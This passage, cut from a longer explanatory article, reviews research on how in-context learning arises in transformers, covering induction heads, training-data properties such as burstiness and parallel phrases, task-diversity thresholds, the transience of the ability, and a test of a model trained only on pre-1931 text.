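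The weights contain only this rule, so A and B can be any tokens, including two that never appeared side by side in the training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads picked out the token that had followed the current one the first time.

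Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model with induction heads predicts such text better. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of the first Harry Potter book as an example. Once induction heads had formed, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

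Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lists with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25 per cent if it had spread its attention evenly over the four types. The model had learned in training that a lion is an animal, but it had to get the number from the prompt.

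### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues trained and examined 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by token position, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in 2020:

score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

Early in training, the score was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. For the large models, the window came 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

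Eight of the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper were at Anthropic by then and also worked on this one. They called the pattern surprising because they would have expected in-context learning to improve gradually during training and to be greater in larger models.

Olsson and colleagues also altered the models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time. A transformer with a single layer cannot form an ordinary induction head, which needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, and the model's in-context learning score never rose much. When they changed the design so that each head could match on the previous token directly, the one-layer model did acquire the ability, and models with more layers acquired it earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context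 learning.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. For these models, they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "medium" and correlational. Other mechanisms that need two layers could have formed during the same period of training.

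The score is also a poor measure of the few-shot learning that made GPT-3 famous. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3's few-shot accuracy on many tasks rose steeply with model size. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which the score misses because it compares positions 50 and 500.

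Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot accuracy directly. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose activations represent the task as a whole, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2. To find the function vector heads, they recorded each head's average activation on correct demonstrations of a task, such as turning words into their opposites. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, inserted the recorded activation, and measured how far it restored the correct answer.

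They switched off the top heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also score highly as function vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. On the token-position measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

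Induction heads may still have been a necessary step. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start as induction heads and change during training, but that no function vector heads become induction heads. They suggest that simple copying makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

### Bursts and rare items

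A model will develop a mechanism for using context only if that mechanism helps it on its training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which kinds of data have this effect in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Two members of the team had each been first author on one of the 2016 meta-learning papers. The team returned to Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters, and trained networks on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by a ninth for the network to label.

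Santoro and colleagues had shuffled the labels between episodes, but Chan and colleagues kept each character's label the same throughout training. The network could therefore succeed by memorising the labels in its weights, without learning from the sequence. To find out whether it had learned to use the sequence anyway, they tested it on characters it had never seen, labelled 0 or 1 at random. Memorised labels were useless for these characters, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

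They varied the data in several ways:

- **Burstiness.** In a "bursty" sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. The more of the training sequences were bursty, the better the network learned from context and the less it memorised.
- **Number of characters.** Going from 100 characters to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, improved learning from context. Each character became rarer, so memorising it was harder.
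- **Variable meaning.** Giving a character several possible labels, or many different handwritten forms, also helped.

The ability needed both bursts and many rare characters. Ordinary text has similar bursts and many rare words. An unusual surname may be absent from thousands of web pages and then occur ten times in one article. A model gains little by storing that surname in its weights, but a lot by using the first mention to predict the next nine.

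GPT-3 also remembers a great many facts, and at first Chan and colleagues could not get one network to do both kinds of learning. They managed it by making some characters much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

frequency of the item with rank r ∝ 1 / r^α

When α was 0, all characters were equally common and the network learned only from context. At higher values it relied on memory. When α was about 1, meaning the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in many languages follow the same law with an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

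The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never beat chance after training on the same data, even with as many parameters as the transformer and a thorough search for good settings. LSTMs had learned from examples in 2001, but on tasks designed for that purpose. OpenAI's 2017 review model was recurrent, so if this result carries over to text, moving to the transformer may have been as important as moving to web pages.

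Chan and colleagues' findings may not fully apply to GPT-3. They trained small networks on images and scored only the last label in each sequence, whereas GPT-3 was trained to predict every token in ordinary prose.

### Parallel phrases

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) worked with real text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They noticed that web pages contain few sequences of neat examples but many phrases built on the same pattern. One of their passages mentions measuring mortality rates "again in 2015" and later gives the figure for infant mortality "in 2013". The first phrase works as a rough demonstration for the second. Some of the translations Radford and colleagues found in WebText could be described the same way.

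To find such pairs automatically, they used the smallest GPT-2 model. They trained it for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the last token of a later phrase better:

strength = log p(last token, after the step) − log p(last token, before the step)

They took the 5 to 20 per cent of pairs with the highest scores and replaced the last token of the later phrase in each pair with a random one. Then they trained all four sizes of GPT-2 further on the damaged text, which came from a public imitation of WebText. For comparison, they trained some copies on clean text and others on text with the same number of random tokens inserted in random places.

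The nine tests included changing the tense of verbs, recognising synonyms and copying words, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Damage to the parallel phrases lowered accuracy, measured as points above guessing, by an average of 51 per cent. Random damage lowered it by about 2 per cent. The average hides a difference between the models, however:

| Model | Clean text | Random damage | Parallel phrases damaged |
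|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 345 million parameters | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion parameters | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

The two largest models lost less than 40 per cent, so the effect could be smaller still in a model the size of GPT-3.

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples per task, those trained with damaged parallel phrases did as well as those trained with random damage, so they had not simply become worse at the tasks. Exact repetition, the pattern that induction heads use most directly, was only part of the explanation. When the researchers left repeated phrases intact and damaged only the other pairs, accuracy still fell by 38 per cent.

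The main weakness is that Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train models from scratch. They started with GPT-2, which could already learn from its prompt, and the damaged text taught it that apparent patterns end in nonsense. The result shows that parallel phrases help maintain the ability. It is less direct evidence that they created it, though that is the natural explanation.

### How many tasks are enough?

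When given a new task, a perfect Bayesian predictor can only choose among the tasks in its training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which a transformer does better than this predictor on new tasks.

They trained a small transformer of GPT-2's design on linear functions, as Garg and colleagues had, but used eight coefficients instead of twenty and drew the functions from a fixed list. Each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One averaged over the functions on the list, weighting each by how well it fitted the examples. The other was ridge regression, a standard method that doesn't use the list and can estimate any linear function.

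With up to about 64 functions in the list, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on those functions and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The effect of more training on the same list changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. With fewer functions than that, more training made the transformer rely more on the list, while with more functions it improved predictions for functions that were not in the list.

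Above the threshold, the transformer learned a more general method than its training objective required, and its training loss was slightly higher than that of a predictor that used the list of training tasks. A larger network needed a longer list before this happened, and weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports similar transitions for nonlinear functions and examines how the variety of the tasks interacts with their number.

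These thresholds can't be applied to web pages, since nobody knows how to count the tasks in them. But the thresholds do suggest why a model trained on a large and varied collection of text might handle new tasks, while one trained on a narrow collection can only recognise tasks it was trained on.

### The ability can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment with settings that strongly favoured learning from context. Most of their runs lasted 50 million training steps, compared with 500,000 in the original runs by Chan and colleagues. The ability rose and then disappeared as the network came to rely on memorised labels, while the training loss fell throughout.

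Deeper networks did not keep the ability any more reliably. More characters or a moderate Zipf skew slowed the decline, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent it. Chan, Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. If training goes on for long enough, the network sees even rare items often, and memory can then become a better guide than the context.

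*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a two-layer network to see what replaced the ability. One test swapped two labels. If training had always paired character X with 24 and Y with 25, the prompt now paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and then showed X again. Early in training the network followed the prompt and answered 25. Later it answered 24, as it had memorized. But it still needed the prompt, and did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from it. It was using the prompt as a list of possible answers and its memory to choose between them. This is close to what Min and colleagues inferred from random labels in much larger language models.

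The two strategies shared most of their mechanism. The heads in the second layer hardly changed, while those in the first layer stopped copying from the previous token. Singh and his co-workers concluded that the slower strategy helps the second layer develop, and that the faster one then uses this layer for a while. When they put exactly the same image in the prompt and the question, learning from the prompt persisted.

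GPT-3 probably never came close to losing the ability in this way. After 50 million steps, the 2023 network would have trained on each of its 32,000 images at least 14,000 times on average, whereas GPT-3's training did not cover its largest source of text even once. The experiment is more relevant to what OpenAI could have predicted, because the scaling laws forecast a falling loss, and in these networks the loss fell both while the ability was growing and while it was disappearing.

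### Python for a model from 1930

These experiments leave some doubt about whether a model trained on ordinary text can learn from a prompt something its training text could not have contained. A model trained only on old documents allows a more direct test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Alec Radford was also the first author of the GPT-2 paper.

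Talkie and a series of related models were tested on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python, a language created decades after the models' training text was written. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models solved a few of the problems. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

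All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to a demonstration. With 100 attempts, some of these may have been lucky edits. Models of the same design trained on modern web pages did far better, although the models trained on old text improved slowly with scale. The filter for later documents also missed some, since talkie can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and it could have missed a page about programming too.

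Even so, the Python almost certainly came from the prompt. The idea of undoing a cipher by reversing the shift could have come from Talkie's training text, because people wrote about ciphers long before 1931. Talkie's best answer therefore seems to combine a skill from its training text with notation from the prompt. Its weak results overall suggest that most of a modern model's programming skill comes from training on programs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on even older text, which could be used to repeat the test.

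### Which of OpenAI's choices were made for this?

In light of this research, several of OpenAI's decisions look well suited to in-context learning, but the company gave a relevant reason for only some of them.

The clearest case is the choice of varied web text. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-2 that the diversity of the data "causes this simple goal to contain naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". This is close to what the later experiments found, but OpenAI had whole tasks such as translation in mind. It did not mention rare words that come in bursts or pairs of phrases with the same structure, both of which seem to help a model learn to use its context.

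The left-to-right objective also helped, because whenever a name or pattern recurs, a model can lower its loss by using the earlier text. Language models had used this objective for years. Radford and colleagues defended it as a way to learn tasks, but not as a way to learn from a prompt.

Longer context windows let a model see more of each document at once. Chen and colleagues found that the two halves of a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average. Cutting a long document into passages of 512 tokens, as in GPT-1, separates two phrases at that distance about two times in three. With GPT-2's 1,024 tokens this happens about one time in three, and with GPT-3's 2,048 about one time in six. Neither the GPT-2 paper nor the GPT-3 paper gives this as a reason for the longer window. Brown and colleagues mention only the room it leaves for demonstrations, which helps in testing but not in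 training.

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-3 acquired the ability without any specific effort to promote it through the objective or the data. This is right about the objective but too strong about the data, given OpenAI's stated hopes for WebText. Still, nobody at the company is on record as selecting pages to teach a model to learn from examples.

Other researchers soon began to train for the ability on purpose. In a method called in-context tuning, they take a language model already trained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on prompts made of demonstrations from many tasks. MetaICL, from 2021, is a well-known example. The training prompts have the same form as those the model will get later, as they did in the meta-learning experiments of 2016. According to *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026), this kind of fine-tuning is more common than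 redesigning the pre-training, mainly because suitable data is scarce. It can also improve an existing model.
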